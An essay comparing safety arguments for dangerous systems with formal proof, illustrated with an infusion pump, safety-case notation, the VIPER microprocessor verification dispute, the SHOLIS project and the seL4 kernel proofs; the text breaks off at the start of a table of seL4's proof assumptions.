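# Judging safety arguments with known gaps against the standard of formal proof

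## Proofs, proof sketches and safety cases

A safety argument is the reasoning people give for deploying a dangerous system such as a reactor, an aircraft, a medical device or an advanced AI model. It is hardly ever a proof. Most safety arguments rely on tests, experience with similar systems and expert judgement, and their authors often admit gaps, so someone has to decide whether those gaps matter.

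Formal proof is the strictest standard for judging a safety argument with known gaps. Published mathematical proofs also fall short of it, and mathematicians have thought hard about which gaps are harmless.

An infusion pump, the bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein, is simple enough to show the differences. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) notes that since 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has asked manufacturers of these pumps for a structured safety argument as part of approval. The example claim here is "this infusion pump never exceeds the set dose".

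### Formal proof

A formal proof is a finite sequence of statements in a formal language, each of which is an axiom, an assumption or the result of applying a fixed rule to earlier statements. The rules depend only on the form of the statements, so programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, can check every step.

Philosophers often call a formal proof a derivation. *Evidence, Proofs, and Derivations* (Aberdein 2019) notes that Yehuda Rav and Jody Azzouni both use the word this way, though they disagree about much else. Engineers and physicists use it to mean a step-by-step calculation, such as working out the flow through a tube from its width and the pressure behind it. Such a calculation may contain approximations that no proof assistant would accept.

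Suppose the set dose is D microlitres and each stroke of the pump delivers s microlitres. The software keeps a counter that starts at zero. Before each stroke it tests whether the counter plus s is at most D. If so, the pump fires and the software adds s to the counter. If not, the pump stays still. Let c(n) be the counter's value after n passes through this loop. A proof that the counter never exceeds D runs as follows.

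1. D ≥ 0. (Assumption.)
2. c(0) = 0. (The program's first instruction.)
3. c(0) ≤ D. (From 1 and 2.)
4. If the pump fires on pass n + 1, then c(n) + s ≤ D. (The program's test.)
5. If the pump fires on pass n + 1, then c(n + 1) = c(n) + s. If it does not, then c(n + 1) = c(n). (The program's update.)
6. If c(n) ≤ D, then c(n + 1) ≤ D. (From 4 and 5, taking the two cases separately.)
7. For every n, c(n) ≤ D. (From 3 and 6, by mathematical induction.)

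A proof assistant would need this proof written in its own language, with line 6 broken into smaller steps. Otherwise, no steps are missing.

The proof's conclusion is about a number in the pump's memory, but the patient cares about how much drug is delivered. The two agree only if every stroke delivers s microlitres and nothing flows between strokes, and the proof establishes neither condition.

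The counter can also differ from the dose delivered because of how the processor stores numbers. Suppose it stores the counter in 16 bits, so that numbers run up to 65,535 and then start again from 0. A nurse sets a dose of 65,530 microlitres, about 65 millilitres, and each stroke delivers 10. After 6,553 strokes the patient has had the full dose. The software now adds 10 to 65,530 and gets 4. Since 4 is less than D, the pump fires again, and it continues until the counter reads 65,524. By then it has delivered 131,060 microlitres, exactly twice the set dose. The theorem that the counter never exceeds D is still true, and its proof is valid even with the faulty arithmetic, but the theorem should be about the number of strokes times s. Proving that requires a further assumption, that D + s is at most 65,535, which the keypad software must enforce.

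The pump's programmers proved that their code met its specification, the precise statement of what the system must do, but the specification was wrong. Farmer (2018) warns in *A New Style of Proof for Mathematics* that a machine can check a proof faultlessly even when the theorem misstates what its author meant. Farmer's remedy is the cross check, which compares the result with independently established facts, often at extreme cases. Mathematicians rely on cross checks but rarely write them down. Running the pump once at the largest dose would have exposed the fault.

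*Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* applies formal verification to a realistic design, an FDA reference model of a pump for patient-controlled pain relief. The engineers translated the model into timed automata, which are diagrams of states and permitted moves with clocks attached, and checked its safety properties. They could state and verify only 20 of the pump's 97 safety requirements in the model. They could have formalised another 23, but the model lacked the information needed to check them. They could not formalise a further 31, but tests of the finished pump could check them.

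### Informal proofs, sketches and the gaps in them

An informal proof is a mathematical argument in ordinary language that qualified readers accept, although it leaves some steps for them to fill in. Nearly every proof in a journal is informal. Farmer notes that readers of such proofs have to deal with ambiguous notation, unstated assumptions and logical gaps. A British defence standard made a similar distinction for software between formal proof and "rigorous argument". A proof sketch is looser still, since it gives the main steps of a proof but leaves some of them unproved. An honest author labels it a sketch.

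For the pump, a sketch might read like this:

> The software counts every stroke and allows the next one only if the total stays within the set dose, so the total cannot exceed the dose. The same argument covers changes of dose during the infusion and restarts after a power cut.

The first sentence skips the induction, which any competent programmer could supply. The second has a more serious problem than it seems, because its claim can be false. If a nurse lowers the dose from 50 millilitres to 20 after 30 have gone in, the total exceeds the set dose before the pump makes another stroke. Somebody has to decide what the claim should have been, perhaps that no stroke ever takes the total above the dose in force at that moment. The power cut requires a design change. If the power fails after a stroke but before the software saves the new count, the pump restarts one stroke behind and can deliver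 one too many. Saving the count before the stroke turns the possible error into an underdose.

The philosopher Don Fallis gave names to these different lapses, and Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, sets out his definitions:

- An inferential gap occurs when the sequence of statements that the mathematician has in mind is not in fact a proof.
- An enthymematic gap occurs when the mathematician has a full sequence in mind and does not state all of it.
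- An untraversed gap occurs when the mathematician has not tried to verify directly that each statement follows from earlier ones by a basic step.

People leave enthymematic and untraversed gaps on purpose, but an inferential gap is a mistake. In the pump sketch, the induction is an enthymematic gap. The phrase "in the same way" covers an untraversed gap, which turns out to be inferential as well when someone tries to fill it in. The two kinds of deliberate gap can look identical on the page, so a reader has to ask the author or work through the missing steps to tell which one is there.

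Mathematicians accept many such gaps. Referees limit some kinds of gap in published proofs, but they may also ask an author to cut detail from the straightforward parts. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran's rule of thumb is that a gap is acceptable if the relevant experts can see it and still find the proof convincing. This fits what mathematicians report about their own refereeing, but it depends on the experts agreeing, which they do not always do. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, which draws on 95 interviews with journal editors and more than 100 referee reports and other letters, found disputes over whether an argument had substantial gaps and so whether it was a proof at all. The editors valued peer review because it "adds a bit of certainty", but they did not believe that it guarantees correctness.

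### Does a complete proof stand behind the incomplete one?

The usual explanation of why gaps in a proof do no harm is what philosophers call the standard view, that any correct informal proof could be turned into a formal one. Hamami (2019), in *Mathematical Rigor and Proof*, calls this almost an orthodoxy among mathematicians and credits the influence of Bourbaki, the collective name of a group of mostly French mathematicians. According to Bourbaki, any doubt about a text is a doubt about whether it could be translated into a formalised language, and mathematicians settle it by writing versions closer and closer to a formal text until going further seems pointless. The American mathematician Saunders Mac Lane called every ordinary proof a sketch, detailed enough to make the translation routine. Azzouni makes the more modest claim that an informal proof indicates that a formal one exists,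 and that this explains why mathematicians agree so readily about which proofs are right.

Rav (1999), in *Why Do We Prove Theorems?*, objected that mathematical knowledge lies in ordinary proofs and goes far beyond the theorems they establish. He imagined an oracle that could rule on the truth of any mathematical statement, and argued that mathematics would decline if mathematicians had one, because new concepts and methods come out of the search for proofs. He also held that formalising a proof separates the symbols from what they were about. Aberdein takes a position that both camps could accept. Perhaps every proof has a formal counterpart, but that counterpart may be unknown, too long to survey, and unlike the original.

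The standard view may give little help in judging a particular gap. Hamami's paper on proof gaps tests three ways of defining a gap by reference to formal proof. The first counts any step for which the author has given no formal proof, so almost every published proof is full of gaps. The second counts only steps for which no formal proof can exist. An author could then write down the axioms, put the prime number theorem on the next line and claim a gapless proof, because researchers have produced a formal proof of that theorem in Isabelle. The third counts any step for which a formal proof is not available by routine work. Experience with proof assistants suggests that the work is almost never routine, and nobody has said precisely what "routine" means here.

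DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, distinguish two readings of the standard view of how informal and formal proofs are linked. On the thin reading, a correct informal proof guarantees only that some formal proof of the same theorem exists, while on the thick reading there is a formal proof that corresponds to this particular argument. Their example is a faulty version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. Suppose N is the largest prime, and let M be one more than the product of all the numbers up to N. No number from 2 to N divides M, so M is prime, which contradicts the assumption. The error is inferring that M is prime. When N = 5, for example, M is 121, which is 11 times 11. Euclid's theorem has a valid formal proof in Lean, but that proof does not make the faulty argument correct.

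DeDeo and Duede hold that a formal proof corresponds to an informal one only if it tracks the informal proof's steps and its theorem adequately represents what the informal theorem meant. Tracking is hard to check at scale. The informal proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a recent result, takes about 13,000 words and has 17 labelled statements, while the Lean version has at least 910 separate declarations. Representation can fail without anyone noticing. An early attempt to formalise the law of quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem about primes, used a definition of "prime" that no number satisfied, so the theorem held trivially. Practitioners guard against this by trying their definitions on many test cases, much as programmers test code. This gives good evidence, though not certainty, that the statement means what it should.

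The thin reading is enough for a hospital, because any formal proof of the right statement will do, whether or not it follows the programmer's original reasoning. But the 16-bit pump went wrong in representation, which engineers can check only by the kind of testing and inspection they already rely on. A machine-checked proof about a device therefore always rests partly on evidence that is not proof.

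In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) deny that formal correctness is either necessary or sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge. They point out that logicians designed formal systems to capture the reasoning that mathematicians already trusted. Incorrect attempts at proofs have sometimes taught mathematicians a great deal. An incorrect proof may therefore be worth publishing, but it does not justify connecting a medical pump to a patient. Part of their argument still applies to safety arguments, because engineers have to revise a pump's software for years, and a proof that none of them understands gives little guidance when the code changes.

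### The safety case

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides it into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, so the developer has to show that it is safe enough.

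Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with regulations that required particular design features. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that a company could obey every rule without thinking through how its plant might fail. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes how Europe shifted to requiring developers and operators themselves to argue that their systems were acceptably safe. It is unclear whether this works better. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly find safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence either way and critics think they create false assurance.

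Engineers usually draw the argument as a diagram, in one of two notations. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the British consultancy Adelard, is named after its three kinds of element. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, has more kinds. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), an engineers' association, maintains the definition of GSN and gives the symbols in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle is a goal, meaning a claim. A parallelogram is a strategy, which explains how lower claims support a higher one. A circle is a solution, which points to an item of evidence. An oval with the letter A marks an assumption, which the standard defines as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". A hollow diamond under a goal or strategy means the author has deliberately left that line of argument undeveloped.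 The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* also describes a simpler related notation, the claim tree.

In words instead of boxes, a safety argument for the pump could look like this:

- Goal 1: the pump never delivers more than the set dose. Context: adult wards, approved tubing, yearly servicing.
- Strategy: deal in turn with each way in which the pump could deliver too much. Assumption: the team has found all the credible ways.
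- Goal 2, under goal 1: the software never orders more strokes than the dose allows. Solution: the machine-checked proof, with the limit on D.
- Goal 3, under goal 1: no stroke delivers more than s microlitres. Solution: bench tests of 200 pumps.
- Goal 4, under goal 1: no drug runs through the tube between strokes, for instance when someone opens the pump door and gravity empties the bag. Undeveloped.

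The formal proof now occupies one line of the argument. The main advantage of the format is that everything the proof left out about the pump's mechanics has its own place. A reader can immediately see that goal 4 has no support and that goal 3 is too strong for its evidence. If 200 pumps pass, an engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 1.5 per cent of all such pumps are faulty. That result does not justify the word "never", so the top claim, which relies on goal 3, is also too strong.

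Drawing an argument as a GSN diagram does not make it sound, as SCSC's standard warns. A GSN diagram is a directed graph without loops, and Aberdein describes formal and informal proofs as directed graphs too. The three differ in what justifies each arrow, which is a fixed rule in a formal proof and the judgement of qualified readers in an informal one. In a safety case, the author asserts that the lower claims are enough for the higher one, and a reviewer has to decide whether they are. Some researchers want engineers to write these steps in logic.

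### Testing an argument that is not a proof

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin supplied the model of argument that most influenced GSN's early development. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958) he divided an argument into data, a conclusion and a warrant, the general rule that leads from the data to the conclusion. A qualifier such as "presumably" shows how strong the conclusion is, backing supports the warrant, and a rebuttal names the exceptions. Goal 3 fits the model well. The data are the 200 bench tests. The warrant is that pumps from one production line behave alike, and its backing is the factory's quality records. The conclusion is that, presumably, no pump on the ward over-delivers, unless wear or heat changes the stroke.

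The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues catalogued more than 90 argument schemes, which are common patterns of reasoning that support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Most schemes come with critical questions, and the argument fails if one of these has no good answer. Suppose the manufacturer argues that last year's model never overdosed anyone and the new one is nearly the same. This is an argument from analogy, and the critical question is whether the two models differ in a way that matters, as they might if the new one has a different motor. If the manufacturer cites a consultant instead, a reviewer asks whether the consultant is an expert in this field, whether other experts agree, and what evidence the opinion rests on. *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering* (Yuan and Kelly, 2011) proposes ten schemes for computer safety, for both authors and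 reviewers to use. Aberdein points out that the rules of deduction count as schemes too, so a reviewer can examine a safety case and the proof inside it with the same method.

A defeater is more specific than a critical question, which comes from a list. It is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. Engineers and philosophers sort defeaters by what they target.

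- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim false. A ward reports a pump that delivered 12 microlitres in a stroke meant to deliver 10.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The scale on the test bench was out of calibration.
- An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence standing and attacks the step to the claim. The bench tests used water, and the drug flows differently.

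Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, who also use a hypothetical drug infusion pump, separate the safety argument, which addresses the hazards, from the confidence argument, which explains why anyone should trust the safety argument. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* connects the two by treating each inference, statement of context and item of evidence as an assertion that a reviewer can challenge. Each challenge that yields a defeater requires further confidence argument. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), which also uses a pump as its example, recommends that safety case authors start the challenge themselves by looking for ways the system may be unsafe.

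Authors cannot answer every defeater. An unanswered defeater becomes a residual doubt when they assess the risk it poses and openly accept it. They first need to know which of four kinds of gap they are accepting.

- An omitted step is a gap that an expert could fill by known means, like the induction in the pump sketch.
- An open step is a gap that nobody yet knows how to fill. No known method leads from 200 bench tests to the word "never".
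- An assumption about the world is a premise about hardware, people or surroundings that no proof can establish, for example that the processor carries out its instructions correctly.
- Unfinished work is a gap that people know how to close and have not closed. If a standard test for free flow exists and the manufacturer has not run it, goal 4 belongs here.

GSN's hollow diamond can mark either unfinished work or an open step, so a reviewer has to ask which it is. Fallis's untraversed gaps pose a similar problem, because nobody can be sure whether such a gap is an omitted step, an open one or an error until someone tries to cross it.

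### How much risk may remain

British law has a test for when a company may stop reducing a risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers speak of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway fell in. The court weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. An employer may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under the 1974 Act, an accused employer must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

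Suppose free flow occasionally kills and a clamp that stops it costs a few pounds per pump. ALARP plainly requires the clamp, but not a redesign costing millions to remove a fault that might hurt one patient in a century. Both judgements need an estimate of how often the harm occurs, and goal 4 of the pump's safety case is still undeveloped. Until someone estimates how often free flow happens on a ward, the manufacturer cannot compare the risk with the cost of reducing it, and so cannot show that the pump satisfies ALARP.

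## The VIPER microprocessor and the dispute over the word "proved"

A proof about an infusion pump's software assumes that the processor carries out its instructions correctly. In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment (RSRE), a British Ministry of Defence research station at Malvern, tried to replace part of that assumption with a proof. It designed a microprocessor called VIPER (Verifiable Integrated Processor for Enhanced Reliability), meant for aircraft, reactor control, medical instruments and weapons. The Ministry feared that computer errors had already caused deaths and would cause more, according to *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, a NASA-sponsored review by Brock and Hunt (1991).

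The designers, John Cullyer, Clive Pygott and John Kershaw, kept the chip simple so that people could reason about it. It has few instructions and no ordinary interrupts. It stops if it meets an illegal instruction, an unexpected arithmetic overflow or a memory that does not respond in time. They described it at four levels:

- The top level is a function called NEXT. It takes the contents of the memory and registers and gives their contents after one instruction.
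- The major-state level splits each instruction into phases, such as fetching it and doing the calculation.
- The block level describes the main parts of the chip, including the arithmetic-logic unit (ALU), and how they connect.
- The gate level lists the logic gates and wires of the circuit. Two manufacturers, Marconi and Plessey, produced these lists.

RSRE planned to prove that each level correctly implemented the one above it. Together, three such proofs would show that the gates did what NEXT required.

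### From instructions to blocks

Cullyer worked out the first proof by hand. RSRE then hired a group at the University of Cambridge to produce machine-checked proofs, and Avra Cohn did the work in HOL, a proof assistant.

Cohn (1988), in *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor*, sets out the theorem that links the top two levels. Let s(n) be the contents of the memory and registers at step n of the major-state machine. Suppose that the machine starts an instruction at step n and takes d steps to finish it. Then

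s(n + d) = NEXT(s(n)).

The value of d depends on the instruction. A procedure call to a fixed address, for example, takes four steps. The proof treats each of the 24 possible paths through the phases as a separate case and shows that no other path exists. It took six months and more than a million elementary inferences.

The work exposed mistakes in the specifications. At the major-state level, the check for illegal instructions was applied to the previous instruction instead of the one just fetched, so the conclusion of Cullyer's hand proof was false. The chips did not have this fault, because the major-state level existed only to make the proofs easier and nobody had built the circuit from it.

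The theorem covers less than its title suggests. The same expression stands for the ALU at both levels, so the proof does not cover what the ALU computes. Cohn points this out herself in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* and adds that nobody could usefully call VIPER "verified" on that basis alone.

The block level does describe the arithmetic, but RSRE had specified that level partly in drawings. Cohn had to turn these into logic, and she worked out some connections by matching the names of wires. In her first attempt she swapped two names. HOL accepted the faulty description and derived plausible results from it, and she found the mistake only later, by chance inspection.

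She then derived by machine what the blocks do for every type of instruction, which took several million inferences. She did not finish the last task, which was to show that these results agree with NEXT. Money and time were short, nobody had developed the necessary theory of bit strings in HOL, and the comparison might have needed the designers' detailed knowledge. She gave her results to the design team, who looked through them and found no obvious errors.

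Some of the missing steps are easy to fill in. For example, to add two 32-bit words, NEXT copies the leading bit of each into a 33rd place, adds them, and keeps the lowest 32 bits of the sum. The block level adds the original words and keeps the lowest 32 bits. The two results agree because copying the leading bit adds either 0 or 2³² to each number, and adding a multiple of 2³² cannot change the lowest 32 bits. Cohn gives other examples in which the agreement is much harder to see, and warns that there could be errors among them.

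Even if completed, her proof would not have covered some of the chip's safety features. NEXT does not cover resets or the time-out that stops the chip when its memory fails to respond. It also treats addition as an operation on strings of bits and never relates those strings to positive and negative whole numbers. A programmer could not use it to prove that a VIPER program adds two such numbers correctly, or that the chip stops whenever the sum is too large. Brock and Hunt report that RSRE knew about the missing resets and time-outs. Including them would have meant modelling time and outside events, and RSRE's scientists were not confident about extending their method that far.

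### From blocks to gates

No formal proof connected the blocks to the gates. Pygott used a method he called intelligent exhaustion, which runs a simulation of the circuit beside a simulation of its specification and compares the outputs. If the two agree for every possible input, the circuit is correct. Trying every combination of inputs separately would take far too long, but the value of an input often doesn't affect the output. When one input of an AND gate is 0, for instance, the output is 0 whatever the other input is, so a single test with the other input marked "unknown" replaces two.

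If the test patterns cover every case, this method amounts to a proof by cases. RSRE ran more than 6,000 patterns and found design errors that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed, but it never proved that the patterns covered every case. The method also fails for large adders, because checking the final carry of a 32-bit adder takes on the order of 2³⁴ patterns, about 17 billion. RSRE therefore divided the ALU into eight 4-bit slices and tested those, relying on ordinary engineering arguments for the logic that joins them.

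Another gap was that the simulations used a hardware language called ELLA, while Cohn's proofs used logic. People had translated the block descriptions from one to the other by hand. The higher-level proofs took the simulation results as axioms, although nothing formal connected the two languages.

Brock and Hunt, of the Texas company Computational Logic, interviewed the designers and the Cambridge team in April 1989. They concluded that engineers had verified VIPER in the traditional sense, by extensive simulation and informal checking, but that "the claims that VIPER has been formally verified are unfounded". They wanted a more rigorous method at the gate level, a proof for the whole ALU, completion of Cohn's proof and a proper specification of whole-number arithmetic. Hunt had designed and verified a rival processor, the FM8501, and the review often compares VIPER unfavourably with the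 FM8501's successor. But the central finding does not depend on that comparison, since Cohn, who had worked on the VIPER project, had already reached a similar conclusion.

### Selling the proof

The advertising was much bolder than the technical reports. In 1987 Cullyer and Pygott wrote in an engineering journal that formal methods had been used to prove that the gate-level designs conformed to the top-level specification. That December a brochure from Charter Technologies, a company selling VIPER tools, claimed that VIPER was the first microprocessor on the market with both a formal specification and "a proof that the chip conforms" to it. The registration form for RSRE's own VIPER symposium in 1988 used the same words. Cohn quotes a similar claim about the gate-level design from another company's article and says it could be called false. Companies had built the chips and were advertising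 them before she began work on the block level.

Charter later sued the Ministry of Defence in the High Court, alleging that it had misrepresented the chip. The Ministry disputed the claim, and Charter went into liquidation before the case could be heard, so no judge ruled on what a seller means by "proved". In June 1991 a minister told Parliament that his department had heard nothing from the liquidators, according to *Charter Technologies liquidation* in Hansard, the official record of debates.

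In *The fangs of the VIPER*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1991) argued that the quarrel over one company's brochure revealed a fundamental disagreement about the meaning of "proof". Cohn meant a formal proof. Pygott's 1985 report on intelligent exhaustion has "Formal Proof" in its title, though its method is simulation. Many engineers and mathematicians would also accept an informal proof.

The advertising was not justified even under a looser meaning of "proved". A simulation described as exhaustive is convincing only if it is exhaustive, and RSRE had not shown that it was. Cohn also reports that the designers understood "verification" to mean complete formal proof in a well-understood logic. If she is right, the people who commissioned the proofs and the person who wrote them agreed on the standard, and the work did not meet it.

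### What a proof about a chip can show

Cohn thought that even a finished proof would not have justified the phrase "a proof that the chip conforms". A proof relates a description of what the designers want to a description of the device, and it cannot establish that either description is accurate. Through her proofs, she found errors in VIPER's specifications that were absent from the chips, apparently because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. A chip could likewise have errors that were absent from the specifications.

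She therefore wanted anyone who called a system "verified" to state which levels the proof connected, what behaviour it left out and what conditions it assumed. Her own results assumed that nobody reset the chip during an instruction and that its memory responded in time. Such conditions appear in the theorem but are easily left out of promotional material. Later projects, such as the operating-system kernel seL4, publish their assumptions alongside their proofs.

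Cohn did not claim to be an expert on reliability, but she guessed that this kind of design proof contributed fairly little to safety, because accidents also depend on mechanical parts, staff training and how people communicate. She wrote that for very hazardous uses, a design verified only at an abstract level and under ideal conditions did not yet seem significantly safer than any other.

The philosopher James Fetzer had made a more general argument in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). Logic can show that a conclusion follows from premises about a machine, but finding out whether a physical machine satisfies those premises requires observation, which can always turn out to be wrong. On this view, no amount of mathematics can prove a physical device correct.

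Kershaw replied for the designers in a foreword to Brock and Hunt's review. He accepted Fetzer's point and acknowledged that Cohn's proof was incomplete in its treatment of arithmetic, but he remained confident in the design because of careful informal argument, simulation and tests of actual chips. RSRE had also repeated the gate-level checks on a later version, VIPER 1A, using a new tool that depended less on hand-written tests. The tool confirmed everything except some comparators, which had too many inputs for it to check. To guard against physical breakdown, two VIPER 1A chips could run side by side and stop if their results differed. Kershaw recognised that this would not help if both chips had the same design fault, so RSRE was paying for a second, independent gate-level design.

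These precautions are sensible and may well have made VIPER a good chip. But Fetzer's argument is not a defence of the gaps that Brock and Hunt found, because it concerns the step from a description to the physical chip, which every chip maker has to take on trust. Brock and Hunt objected to the steps between one description and another, where a proof was possible but RSRE did not have one.

### A standard that asked for proof

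During the dispute over VIPER, the UK Ministry of Defence was writing rules for the software it bought. *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56* (Tierney, 1991) traces this work from the early 1980s to a controversial draft in 1989. In April 1989, a minister said that consultation would settle how far formal methods should be compulsory (Hansard, 1989). The result was Interim Defence Standard 00-55, *Procurement of Safety Critical Software in Defence Equipment* (1991), which made formal methods mandatory for safety-critical software but did not cover the safety of the whole system. Some suppliers protested that the technology was not ready.

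The standard used "formal proof" much as logicians do, and called for formal proofs where the design needed the highest assurance. Because formal proofs take skilled people so much time, the standard also provided for a lower level of assurance, at which a developer could offer a rigorous argument, which gives the main steps of a proof without the detailed manipulation of symbols. A rigorous argument did not count as a substitute for formal proof under the standard.

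The first project completed under these rules was apparently SHOLIS, a system that advises a ship's crew whether it is safe for a helicopter to take off or land. It compares sensor readings with the limits for each type of helicopter and sounds an alarm when conditions exceed them. A wrong answer could lead to the loss of an aircraft. Engineers at Praxis Critical Systems wrote the software and used proof in two places.

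The engineers wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and gave about 150 proofs, all rigorous arguments, covering some 500 pages. Most showed that an operation always has a permitted result in the circumstances where someone might use it. For the code, which was written in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada, they used proof tools. These generated about 9,000 formulae that had to be true for the code to meet its specification and run without errors such as division by zero. A program proved 6,800 of them automatically, and engineers dealt with nearly all the rest using an interactive proof checker.

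In *The Value of Verification*, King, Hammond and colleagues recorded each phase's share of the faults found and of the project's 19 person-years. The last column divides the first share by the second.

| Phase | Faults found (%) | Effort (%) | Faults per unit of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z proof | 16 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| System validation test | 21.5 | 9.5 | 2.3 |
| Code proof | 5.5 | 4 | 1.4 |
| Integration test | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
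| Unit test | 16 | 25 | 0.6 |
| Acceptance test | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

The rest of the faults were found during specification, design, coding and other work. Proof of the specification found as many faults as unit testing, which checks small pieces of code separately, and took a tenth of the effort.

Some of that advantage may come from going first, when there were more faults left to find, but the specification had already passed formal reviews by two teams. King, Hammond and colleagues also report, in *Is Proof More Cost-Effective Than Testing?*, that a separate team at Praxis studied the same specification to write system tests while the proofs were under way. With similar effort, the test writers found four faults in the specification, while the proofs revealed 50.

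The paper sorts 32 of the faults by type. Eleven were contradictions, where the specification set incompatible requirements, and seven were missing cases. In another ten, the specification described the wrong behaviour or left a value undefined, but the proof could still have succeeded. The engineers noticed these faults because they had to understand the specification thoroughly to write the proof. A tool that produced the same proofs without human help might have missed them.

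Code proof scored lower partly because it started after much of the testing. It found one serious bug, a route through the program that broke a safety condition. Once the engineers understood the bug, a developer could reproduce it by pressing a few buttons. Testing was needed to find faults in two critical calculations, because SPARK's proof tools could not reason precisely about rounding.

These results come from one project with about 330 faults, and nobody had analysed how serious the faults were. Three of the four authors worked for Praxis, which also sold the SPARK tools. The figures are good evidence that proof can find faults cheaply in a simple, single-processor system, but they do not measure how safe the finished SHOLIS was.

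### The gaps and the buyers

SHOLIS had gaps of its own. The main ones in the two projects were these:

| Gap | Kind | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER: agreement between the blocks and NEXT | Unfinished work, including some omitted steps | Cohn, who published it, and RSRE |
| VIPER: coverage of the test patterns, and the whole ALU | Unfinished work | RSRE, whose staff discussed the testing with the reviewers |
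| VIPER: resets and memory time-outs | Open step for RSRE's method | RSRE |
| VIPER: whether the descriptions match the silicon | Assumption about the world | Cohn and the designers |
| SHOLIS: a few code proofs that would have repeated earlier ones | Omitted steps | Praxis |
| SHOLIS: rounding in critical calculations | Open step for the SPARK tools, which engineers covered by hand analysis | Praxis |
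| SHOLIS: the compiler and the hardware drivers | Assumptions about the world | Praxis |

Praxis tested some of these assumptions. Its engineers found a bug in the compiler's optimizer and switched the optimizer off. They also measured the program's timing and memory use, which made them more confident in the figures they had calculated.

Customers could not have learned about any of the gaps in the VIPER proof from the advertisements. They could have learned about most of them from Cohn's reports, but her first report on the block level appeared in 1988, after the advertising had begun. For SHOLIS, Praxis published an account of what its engineers had left unproved, but the SHOLIS customer did not review any of the proofs. They were checked by a Praxis team that was independent of the developers but belonged to the same company. The team reviewed the code proofs and a sample of the Z proofs,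 in which it found only typographical errors.

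## What machine-checked proofs leave unproved in the seL4 kernel and the libcrux library

VIPER's designers never completed the chain of proofs from their specification to the circuit. In 2009 a research group in Sydney completed a chain from a specification to working C code for seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so one fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. The group kept seL4 small, at 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and ran device drivers outside it as ordinary programs. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) sets out the proof, which the group believed was the first for a complete general-purpose kernel.

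### From the specification to the C code

The group described the kernel at three levels in the proof assistant Isabelle:

- The abstract specification gives the effect of every request a program can make to the kernel, without fixing how the kernel achieves it. It is 4,900 lines long.
- The executable specification, at 13,000 lines, adds the data structures and algorithms. The group generated it automatically from a prototype in the programming language Haskell.
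- The C code is what runs. Programmers wrote it by hand to make it fast, and a translator read it into Isabelle using a formal model of the C language.

The scheduler, which chooses the next task to run, shows how the levels differ. In the abstract specification it may pick any task that is ready, or the idle task. In the executable specification it searches queues in order of priority and takes the first ready task. The C code does the same search with arrays and pointers.

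A lower level refines a higher one if everything it can do is something the higher level allows. To prove this, the group defined a relation that matches states of the two levels. Suppose that state s of the lower level matches state σ of the higher one. The group showed that

if the lower level can move from s to s′, then the higher level can move from σ to some σ′ that matches s′.

Two levels that start in matching states stay matched, by induction, as in the proof about the infusion pump's counter. The group proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable specification, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

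The proof covers anything a user program is able to do, so it applies to buggy and malicious programs too. If its assumptions hold, no program can crash the kernel or send it into an endless loop.

The group proved more than 150 invariants, which are facts that hold before and after every request. One is that only the idle task is ever in the idle state. The invariants took up 80 per cent of the effort on the first refinement.

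The seL4 proof is 200,000 lines long, about 23 lines for every line of C. It took about 20 person-years, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. Nine of the 20 went into general tools and libraries, and Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six. Verifying one new feature took about a person-year, even though it changed less than 5 per cent of the code.

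Student projects and a port to another processor had exposed 16 defects in the kernel code before work on the C proof began in earnest, and the proof then revealed another 144. Most were simple slips, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole. In one case, the interrupt hardware returned 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but a line of code tested for 0. The first refinement also led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one, about half of them to correct bugs.

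### What the seL4 proofs assume

*What the Proofs Assume*, which seL4's developers keep up to date, lists the kernel proofs' assumptions and adds to the list Klein and colleagues published in 2009. The table sorts these assumptions by kind.

| Assumption | Position in 2026 | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
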